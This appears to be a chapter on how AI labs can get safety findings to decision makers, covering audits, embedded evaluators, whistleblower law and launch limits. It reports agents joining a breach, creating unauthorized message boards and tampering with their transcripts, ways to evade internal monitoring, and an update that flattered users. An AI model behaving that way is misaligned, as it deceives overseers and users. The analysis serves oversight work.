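In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) considered what internal auditors should examine, who should employ them, how often they should work and what they should see. Their ratings are informed judgements based on auditing standards and earlier research, not on a trial at a lab. The table applies their levels of audit to the imaginary finding and gives their ratings in the last two columns.

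| Level of audit | What auditors could check about the three working answers | Cost and disruption | How quickly the result goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether a repeat of the test gives similar answers, and whether the filter blocks them | High | Quickly |
| System | Whether monitors flagged the attempts, and whether the register kept the entry | Medium | Moderately |
| Governance | Whether the decision maker saw the evidence, had authority to accept the risk and gave reasons | Low | Slowly |

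Governance audits are the cheapest kind of audit and the most directly relevant to whether findings reach decision makers, but they can mislead if nobody checks the technology. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident-handling policies in 2017, when attackers exploited a weakness that the company had known about and failed to patch.

Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible way to staff internal audit is to have an in-house chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Employees know the company and can handle its most sensitive material, while the outsiders make it harder to accuse the company of checking its own work. An auditor who comes from the safety team should wait a while before checking controls she helped design.

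Timing is a bigger problem. Internal auditors normally review high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A lab on that schedule would launch three models between audits. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, longer than some of the testing periods described earlier. Internal audit is therefore a poor way to check each release in advance, but a better way to check whether the release process works.

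Suppose a lab wrongly closed five of its last 100 findings, and an auditor reviews 20 of the 100 at random. She has a 68 per cent chance of picking at least one of the five. If the lab wrongly closed only one, her chance of picking it is 20 per cent. She is fairly likely to discover a habit of wrongly closing findings but would probably miss a single serious mistake, so she should read every high-severity finding and sample the rest.

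Policies and organization charts show an auditor what a company intends, but she also needs interviews and incident records to see what staff do under pressure. Gomez and colleagues argue that without those interviews and records, she can judge only how a control is designed.

No leading lab is publicly known to have internal auditors who check whether safety findings reach the board. Large listed companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet have internal audit departments, but at the end of 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Anthropic has promised a yearly outside review of some of these matters, but it covers only procedure.

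### What OpenAI's directors were not told

Auditors can report to a board only if it wants to hear from them. Former OpenAI directors have said they learned little by other means. Helen Toner was on the board when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and left after he returned days later. In a May 2024 podcast interview, she said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it basically impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

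Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied that an outside law firm had reviewed the dismissal and found that concerns about product safety or security had not caused it. That finding is about the directors' motives, so it does not contradict Toner's account of what they knew.

In 2025 the journalist Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India before the model's release, without the approval of a safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI's independent directors found out by chance, from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, rather than from management.

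### What directors and trustees can see now

OpenAI's directors have much stronger formal powers today. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments about the Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would permit it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the non-profit parent. He is not on the board of the business, but may observe its meetings.

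The committee's powers have grown, but its information has not clearly improved as much. Leadership briefs it on safety tests before major releases. The committee can demand more, but its members have to know what to ask for, and they can't request the file on a message board they have never heard of. An internal auditor would help, particularly if she met the committee without executives present.

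Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gets more information, because each Risk Report comes with the staff's criticisms. Those criticisms are probably the trustees' best protection against a report that plays down a finding, provided that the employees who write them know about that finding. The trustees can ask for an outside review, but they usually get the information after the executives have decided. They can also replace directors, but that is a slow way to deal with a problem with one model.

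### Three investigators, six days

The first outside investigation of a major AI incident took place at OpenAI's offices. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control such models. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

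OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI proposed one of them, which was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreed period began on 26 June, though almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs, so nobody from outside examined how staff had handled the warnings.

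The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, and noted the gaps in their drafts. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' main message board. This material changed their account considerably. For example, they had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned on the last visit that it was an agent's name.

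To read every transcript in six days, the three people would each have had to read about 72 a day, and many ran to millions of tokens (word fragments). They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack. Sol missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two datasets in another. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

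The investigation still found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also worked out how to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran, and the investigators found small experiments of this kind in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Such tampering matters beyond this incident because labs rely on transcripts to find incidents. Fortune (2026) counted 91 pages in the outsiders' report and 37 in OpenAI's. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) found OpenAI's report disappointing on decision making and safety culture, and the outsiders' report far more revealing about the agents.

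According to a footnote, several researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. OpenAI's leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board when they restarted the tests in July. It is unclear when the researchers learned of the tendency, but the outside investigators learned of it by talking to nine staff members. They were not looking for it, because events in May were outside their scope.

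*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) gave OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders but objected that the company had chosen them and decided what they saw. The researchers could not query the unreleased model that ran 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and gave feedback on structure and tone. METR took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, and stood by its conclusions. But it acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing. This is a milder version of the pressure on the head of evaluations who depends on her superior's goodwill.

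A fuller investigation would need more access. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, to remove parts of the data and see how the model changes. This might explain where the behaviour came from, which the July investigation did not try to establish.

### Reading what the public cannot

At Anthropic, outsiders have mostly checked the company's own arguments. METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February Risk Report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but it relied on other evidence and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic was expected to revise the report, apparently because of the review.

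In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the discussion of misalignment in Anthropic's August report. They worked only from the internal version, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

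The withheld examples were in a report that Anthropic's executives and directors could read. The outsiders corrected the public's impression, but there is no sign that they told the board anything managers had hidden. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much wider access. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two.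 Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

"Less than two" and "about two, and perhaps more" both fairly describe such an estimate, but they would leave a reader with different levels of concern. As in the experiments on retelling, the conclusion was passed on without the doubt. METR could notice this only because it had both versions.

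### Evaluators with a desk

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar public commitment for his company on 12 September.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up its veto over publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories,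 such as customer data and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it finds the redactions justified.

These terms are much better than those of the earlier review. The Columbia investigators found information in e-mails and conversations that was missing from all the official minutes. An evaluator who works inside the lab has some chance of finding such information before an accident.

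OpenAI's progress is harder to judge. On 22 October METR described a pilot exercise in which it had deep access to OpenAI (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). METR found a way for agents to keep hundreds of recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. It estimated that only 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting safeguards in use, but METR had not checked the fixes.

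That month Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. One of them had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or narrow METR's work. By November, OpenAI had instead begun what it called a first phase of embedded assessments, with outsiders working on site. This is a real start on Altman's promise, but it is not yet the ongoing access he described.

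### Reviewers on the payroll

Anthropic has a second embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and pays for its work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but does not yet exist. There are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or must report.

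The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, are a good reason to take this question seriously. They killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to "authorized representatives", who were Boeing employees but were supposed to act for the FAA.

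The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that representatives had failed several times to alert the FAA to possible safety or certification problems. In 2013, for example, Boeing staff worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A representative agreed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

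Boeing also made bad engineering assumptions. The committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, so paying reviewers independently does not guarantee that they will judge independently. But the survey suggests how a reviewer can stop being useful even if nobody orders her to keep quiet. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each representative individually and prohibited Boeing's supervisors from interfering with their work. The equivalent for a lab would be to let its board or an outside fund choose and pay the reviewers.

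### Context, secrecy and a revocable pass

Outsiders often lack context, as shown by the confusion over "PHASEONE", which employees would probably have cleared up quickly. Embedding an evaluator in the lab helps, because she can ask colleagues, but it also creates friendships that may make her reluctant to criticize. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

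Evaluators with friends at a frontier lab may be less independent, but few people understand frontier models and have no such friends. An accountant with no understanding of AI would be more independent but could easily miss the three working answers. A lab could rotate its evaluators, require them to disclose these friendships, and pair them with internal auditors who know the company but answer to the board.

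Confidentiality is a harder problem to solve. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR described the company's right to redact as covering any non-public information, but the categories announced in October were narrower. Readers cannot check the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

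METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. In an earlier review of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and assessed whether removing them was reasonable. Commercial secrecy is no reason to keep anything from the company's own directors. An evaluator could send them the full version directly, without letting the executives it criticizes edit it first.

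Gyges also objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors act for a government, and a bank can't ask them to leave. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic could still withdraw, though the pledge makes doing so embarrassing.

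Outside access is useful even if a company can withdraw it. METR's pilot at OpenAI led to fixes, and collecting transcripts for METR led Anthropic to an incident that its own search had missed. A law could make access permanent. Until one exists, a company could give its board's safety committee the sole right to end access, so that a manager whose launch is under review could not cut off an evaluator. It could also publish the reasons whenever access is ended.

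## What makes employees report a problem or keep silent?

Outside evaluators, auditors and boards depend on employees who are willing to talk. Others may later lose, change or overrule a finding, but the person who noticed it has to mention it first, and that person may have good reasons not to.

Suppose the red-teamer values a fix for the three working answers at 100 points and thinks a report has a 10 per cent chance of leading to one. The expected benefit of reporting is then 10 points. She also thinks it has a 15 per cent chance of damaging her career, a loss she puts at 80 points, so the expected loss is 12 points. She therefore stays silent, even though she cares more about the fix than about her career.

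An employee who is keeping quiet about a problem would report it if her managers convinced her that the chance of a fix was 20 per cent, or that the risk to her career was only 10 per cent. An anonymous hotline could cut that risk to 2 per cent, for an expected loss of 1.6 points. But if the chance of a fix falls to 1 per cent because nobody can ask an anonymous reporter questions, she would still keep quiet.

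These numbers are invented, and few people would do this calculation before talking to a manager. But studies of silence at work find that people worry both that speaking up will hurt them and that it won't achieve anything.

### Fear and futility

Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that silence can be a shared habit rather than individual timidity. In their account, it starts with managers who dislike negative feedback and believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers keep decisions at the top, create few ways for employees to raise problems, and react badly to those who do. Employees compare experiences and come to believe that speaking up is pointless and dangerous. A newcomer can pick up this belief from colleagues without seeing a manager punish anyone.

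The paper was theoretical, but in 2003 Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin published interviews with 40 employees in several industries. 85 per cent said they had at least once kept an important concern from their boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers, and a quarter thought that speaking up would make no difference. Forty interviews cannot establish how common silence is in general, but they suggest that a company could forbid retaliation and still hear few concerns, because the rule would not stop colleagues from thinking badly of someone who spoke up.

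### The hospital units with more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, expected to find that better-led hospital teams made fewer drug errors. She studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Medical investigators spent six months looking for errors in patient records and collecting reports from staff, while Edmondson surveyed the staff about their managers and teamwork. The units' error rates ranged from about 2 to about 24 per 1,000 patient-days, but the units with better leadership and working relationships had the higher rates.

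Edmondson suspected that these units were more open about their errors, not more careless. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results observed the units and interviewed their staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by recorded errors. In her 1996 paper, Edmondson concluded that fear of blame had kept many errors in the less open units from being recorded.

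Eight units is a very small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each unit really made. Some units with high counts may have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. The assistant's independent ranking makes Edmondson's explanation more convincing but doesn't rule out this alternative.

Status also affects who speaks up. In 2006 Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson reported a survey of 1,440 staff in 23 intensive care units for newborns. Doctors generally felt safer speaking up than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap was smaller in units whose leaders invited and appreciated others' views. At a lab, a contractor who rates a model's answers may likewise need more encouragement to speak up than a senior researcher.

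A low number of reports can mean that employees are afraid. Suppose staff at one lab report 30 of its 40 serious problems in a year, while staff at another report eight of 80. Anyone who compares only the number of reports would think the second lab is safer, although it has twice as many serious problems. If the second lab's managers then make reporting less frightening, staff might report 40 of the 80 problems instead of eight. A bonus for reducing the number of reports would penalize the managers for this improvement.

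### How pilots report their own mistakes

American aviation has spent fifty years trying to make people less afraid to report safety problems. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

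The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the programme in 1976. It still runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA pays for.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others can report problems to NASA. They write their contact details on a strip at the top of the form. Experienced aviation specialists read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. The specialists then return the strip without keeping a copy, and remove names and other identifying details from the account. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

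The returned strip also gives the reporter proof for the FAA that she filed a report. The FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence if she reported within 10 days, broke the rule unintentionally, and has had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years. It may still record the violation. The offer excludes crimes, accidents and conduct that suggests a person is not competent to hold a licence, so that reckless pilots cannot avoid punishment by filing a report. If a report describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

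NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than 2 million. NASA alerts people who can correct urgent hazards, and publishes anonymized accounts in a database and a monthly newsletter. But it cannot order anyone to fix anything and generally does not verify the reports. Because reporting is voluntary, and some people report mainly for the immunity, the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. After NASA returns the strip that identifies the reporter, nobody can ask that person follow-up questions.

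An AI lab could copy the most important feature of aviation's reporting system, which is that the people who receive reports do not punish the reporters. Removing names would help less at a lab than it does in aviation. Thousands of flights use a busy airport each week, so an account without a date or an airline could come from almost anyone. At the imaginary lab, perhaps four people have seen the three working answers, so even an unnamed report about them could be traced to a small group.

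The immunity would also help some employees more than others. An engineer who accidentally connected a test to the internet is in much the same position as a pilot who strayed from her altitude, and an offer of leniency gives him a reason to report before somebody else finds out. It would help the red-teamer less, because she has broken no rule and is more worried about annoying the people who want to launch.

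### Equity in exchange for silence

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. According to the commentary *OpenAI Exodus*, the terms also forbade them to reveal that the promise existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage and later released former employees from the promise.

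Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. In June 2024, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

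In another dispute that year, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said the company told him that a memo about security was the reason he was dismissed rather than given a warning. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure.

### Three dismissals and two explanations

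Safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies in October 2026, say their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI accused the three of giving confidential information to an outside safety organization. Sinkewicz (2026) relayed the first report of the case on 1 October in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*.

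NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Korbak, METR's former contact at OpenAI, as writing that the only reason the company gave for firing him was the way he communicated with METR, and that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety groups.

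Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's e-mail. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that she had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so. By their account, she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. They also say that Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that all three worked within the norms of the time.

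OpenAI disputes this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo with NPR that read, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

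OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. That is hard for OpenAI to check or for the researchers to prove, because the messages are gone.

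If the researchers are right, their colleagues have learned that they could lose their jobs in October for a practice their managers accepted in September. The safest response would then be to avoid outsiders altogether.

Even if OpenAI is right that the three broke clear rules, their colleagues still don't know which actions broke which rules, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly. An employee who was about to ask METR whether a strange transcript matters can't tell whether she would be doing her job or repeating the offence. If she is cautious, she will avoid some contacts that OpenAI wants her to have.

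The same caution could also lead employees to report less inside the company. They sometimes need an outside specialist to tell them whether an observation is worth reporting. They may also wonder whether sending a sensitive transcript to the wrong colleague would count as mishandling it. Evaluators who work on site at the lab would also learn less if staff stopped talking freely to them.

OpenAI has secrets to protect and may have good legal reasons not to discuss individual cases, but it could publish rules with examples without mentioning the three. Korbak and colleagues asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

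It is unknown how much the dismissals have discouraged reporting. The researchers' warning is plausible, but they no longer work at OpenAI and have an interest in how people see the case. Twenty House Democrats wrote to the company on 29 October asking, among other things, whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

### What California's law protects

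California's *SB 53*, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing some employees, called "covered employees", for reporting certain information, or from using a contract or policy to stop them. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

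The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or that the company has violated the act.

Under SB 53, covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A red-teamer almost certainly qualifies, but a software engineer who notices agents using a message board may not. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, other employees are protected if they report a violation of the act, but only covered employees are protected if they report a danger that breaks no law. The institute finds the boundary between the two groups unclear.

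Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The three working answers at least pose a kind of danger that the definition covers. OpenAI's unnamed team would have found it much harder in May to argue that a message board threatened harm on this scale.

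Sayidali and colleagues write that SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above this threshold, but the threshold does not apply to reports that the company has violated the act. A large developer violates the act if it breaks its own safety framework, so an employee is protected if she reports that the company broke a promise in its framework to tell the board about a finding. If the promise is vague, it is much harder to show that the company broke it.

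Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide a reasonable internal process for covered employees to report anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief that the danger or violation exists. According to the copy of the statute on FindLaw, the company must update her every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. The company must share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a disclosure with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

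This is the most direct legal route from a tester to a company's directors, but it is slow. If someone had used it on 26 May to report the message board, the company would have owed her one update before the breach on 11 July, and the directors might not have heard about the report by then.

Companies must notify covered employees of their rights. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) mentions workplace posters and a yearly written notice. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That should help because, as Sayidali and colleagues describe, employees can rarely prove why a company got rid of them.

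These provisions don't name outside evaluators or journalists as recipients. An employee who talks to METR therefore depends mostly on her company's own rules, so it is more important that she can understand them.

### Washington and Brussels

Sayidali and colleagues note that no single federal law protects American whistleblowers, and protections for private-sector employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Neither had become law by late August.

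The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The EU's AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. A tester employed in San Francisco could use it, but European law may not protect her job.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People protected** | Covered employees, and other staff who report violations | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants |
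| **Dangers that break no law** | Catastrophic risks only | Substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Generally not protected |
| **Telling the public** | Not protected by these provisions | Not expressly protected | Protected in some cases, such as imminent danger or a failure to act on earlier reports |
| **Reply to the reporter** | Monthly updates | No requirement | Feedback within about three months |

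The federal bill would apply to smaller dangers than California's law and protect more people, including contractors. Covering contractors is important because labs often hire outsiders to red-team models or rate their answers. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken a law, only that they themselves had acted in good faith.

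AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would extend the AWPA to protect employees who go public after other channels have failed, or when the danger is serious and imminent. It would also let courts intervene as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, and ban confidentiality and non-disparagement terms that discourage reports. Going public about an AI lab is risky because the details of a dangerous capability can help people who want to use it. That risk is a good reason to make private channels work, but a weak reason to leave employees unprotected when those channels fail.

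### A channel the red-teamer would use

The imaginary lab should send reports to someone who gains nothing from the launch and has no say over the reporter's pay, such as the head of internal audit. If the red-teamer wants to stay anonymous, a case number and a private mailbox would let an investigator ask her which prompts she used. This avoids the main weakness of the hotline in the opening example, which gave the company no way to follow up.

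In a small team, colleagues may guess who reported a problem even if the report is anonymous. The lab could therefore require someone outside the employee's management chain to approve any dismissal, demotion or poor review in the year after her report. The lab could still dismiss her for a real offence, but a launch manager could not arrange her dismissal alone.

Rules on outside contact should name the organizations employees may talk to and give examples of what they may share. For anything else, a designated person could answer questions such as "May I show METR this transcript?" in writing within a working day. The company should not discipline an employee for following the answer, even if it later decides the answer was wrong.

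Urgent reports need a faster route. If an agent may be reaching the internet, any employee should be able to page the staff who answer the most severe automatic alerts, without first deciding whether the danger is catastrophic or which form to use.

The lab should also tell the red-teamer what happened to her report, including the reasons if somebody with authority accepted the risk. She may still disagree, but she will know that somebody read it, and her colleagues will hear about that. The number of reports may well rise as a result, so the board should know in advance not to press managers to reduce it.

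## What makes a finding change the decision?

A lab's decision can be a bad one even if the lab tells the red-teamer exactly why somebody accepted the risk of her three working answers. OpenAI's executives received two employees' warning about unmonitored tests, replied to it and carried on, so better reporting channels would have changed little.

Overruling a finding is sometimes right, so the aim should be to make it hard to overrule a sound finding for a bad reason. A company can do much of this before it has any findings, by deciding which results stop a launch, who has to prove what, and who can refuse to approve it.

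### Limits set in advance

Most safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels. When a model reaches one, the company must have certain safeguards in place. A launch-blocking test affects the decision more directly. If the model fails it, the company delays the launch, however good the other results are. Many tests have neither effect. Staff report the scores, and the decision maker weighs them against everything else.

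Setting a limit early helps because nobody yet knows which model will exceed it or what the delay will cost. In January, the launch manager might readily agree that a model that helps novices make pathogens must wait. In March, with customers expecting the model within days, she may think of several reasons to make an exception for the three answers that exceeded the limit.

Operators of American nuclear power plants work under limits of this kind. Each plant's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work while the reactor is running and how long the reactor may run without it. If an emergency diesel generator fails, for example, the operator typically has 72 hours to repair it and must then begin shutting down the reactor, even if its managers are sure the plant is safe. To relax the limit, the operator has to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to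 amend the licence.

An AI lab can copy the form of these rules more easily than their content. A generator either starts or doesn't, and engineers know why the plant needs it. Nobody knows as well how much help to a novice is too much. The lab also writes, interprets and amends most of its limits itself.

### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI had no limit on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, when it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update was overly flattering, and it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI soon withdrew it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to release the update.

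OpenAI ran its updates through fixed sets of test questions, asked experienced staff to try them, and compared them with the existing version on a small number of users (an A/B test). It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered misuse by malicious users. It used its tests for deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block launches. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems.

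OpenAI's update did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of their unease alone, and it launched the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *2nd May 2025* that he thought the biggest mistake was overruling the human testers on the basis of the automated tests and the A/B test.

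The A/B test was also a poor check for this fault. It relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had added the same kind of rating as a reward in the update's training. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval, so the good result was weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic.

In fairness to whoever made the decision, no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The decision maker had to weigh vague discomfort against clear numbers. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the previous year but has not published how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine.

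OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is testers' judgements and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. The system card for GPT-5, published that August, reported much lower sycophancy scores than GPT-4o's.

The commercial pressure continued. In November 2025 the New York Times reported that users in the A/B test had been more likely to return daily to the flattering version. It also reported that the head of ChatGPT had told staff in October that the safer model was not connecting with users, and had set a goal of raising daily use. The best sign that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch at OpenAI came in September 2026, when the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor. But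 OpenAI made that decision under intense public scrutiny, so it is weak evidence of how the company would handle a minor update that nobody outside was watching.

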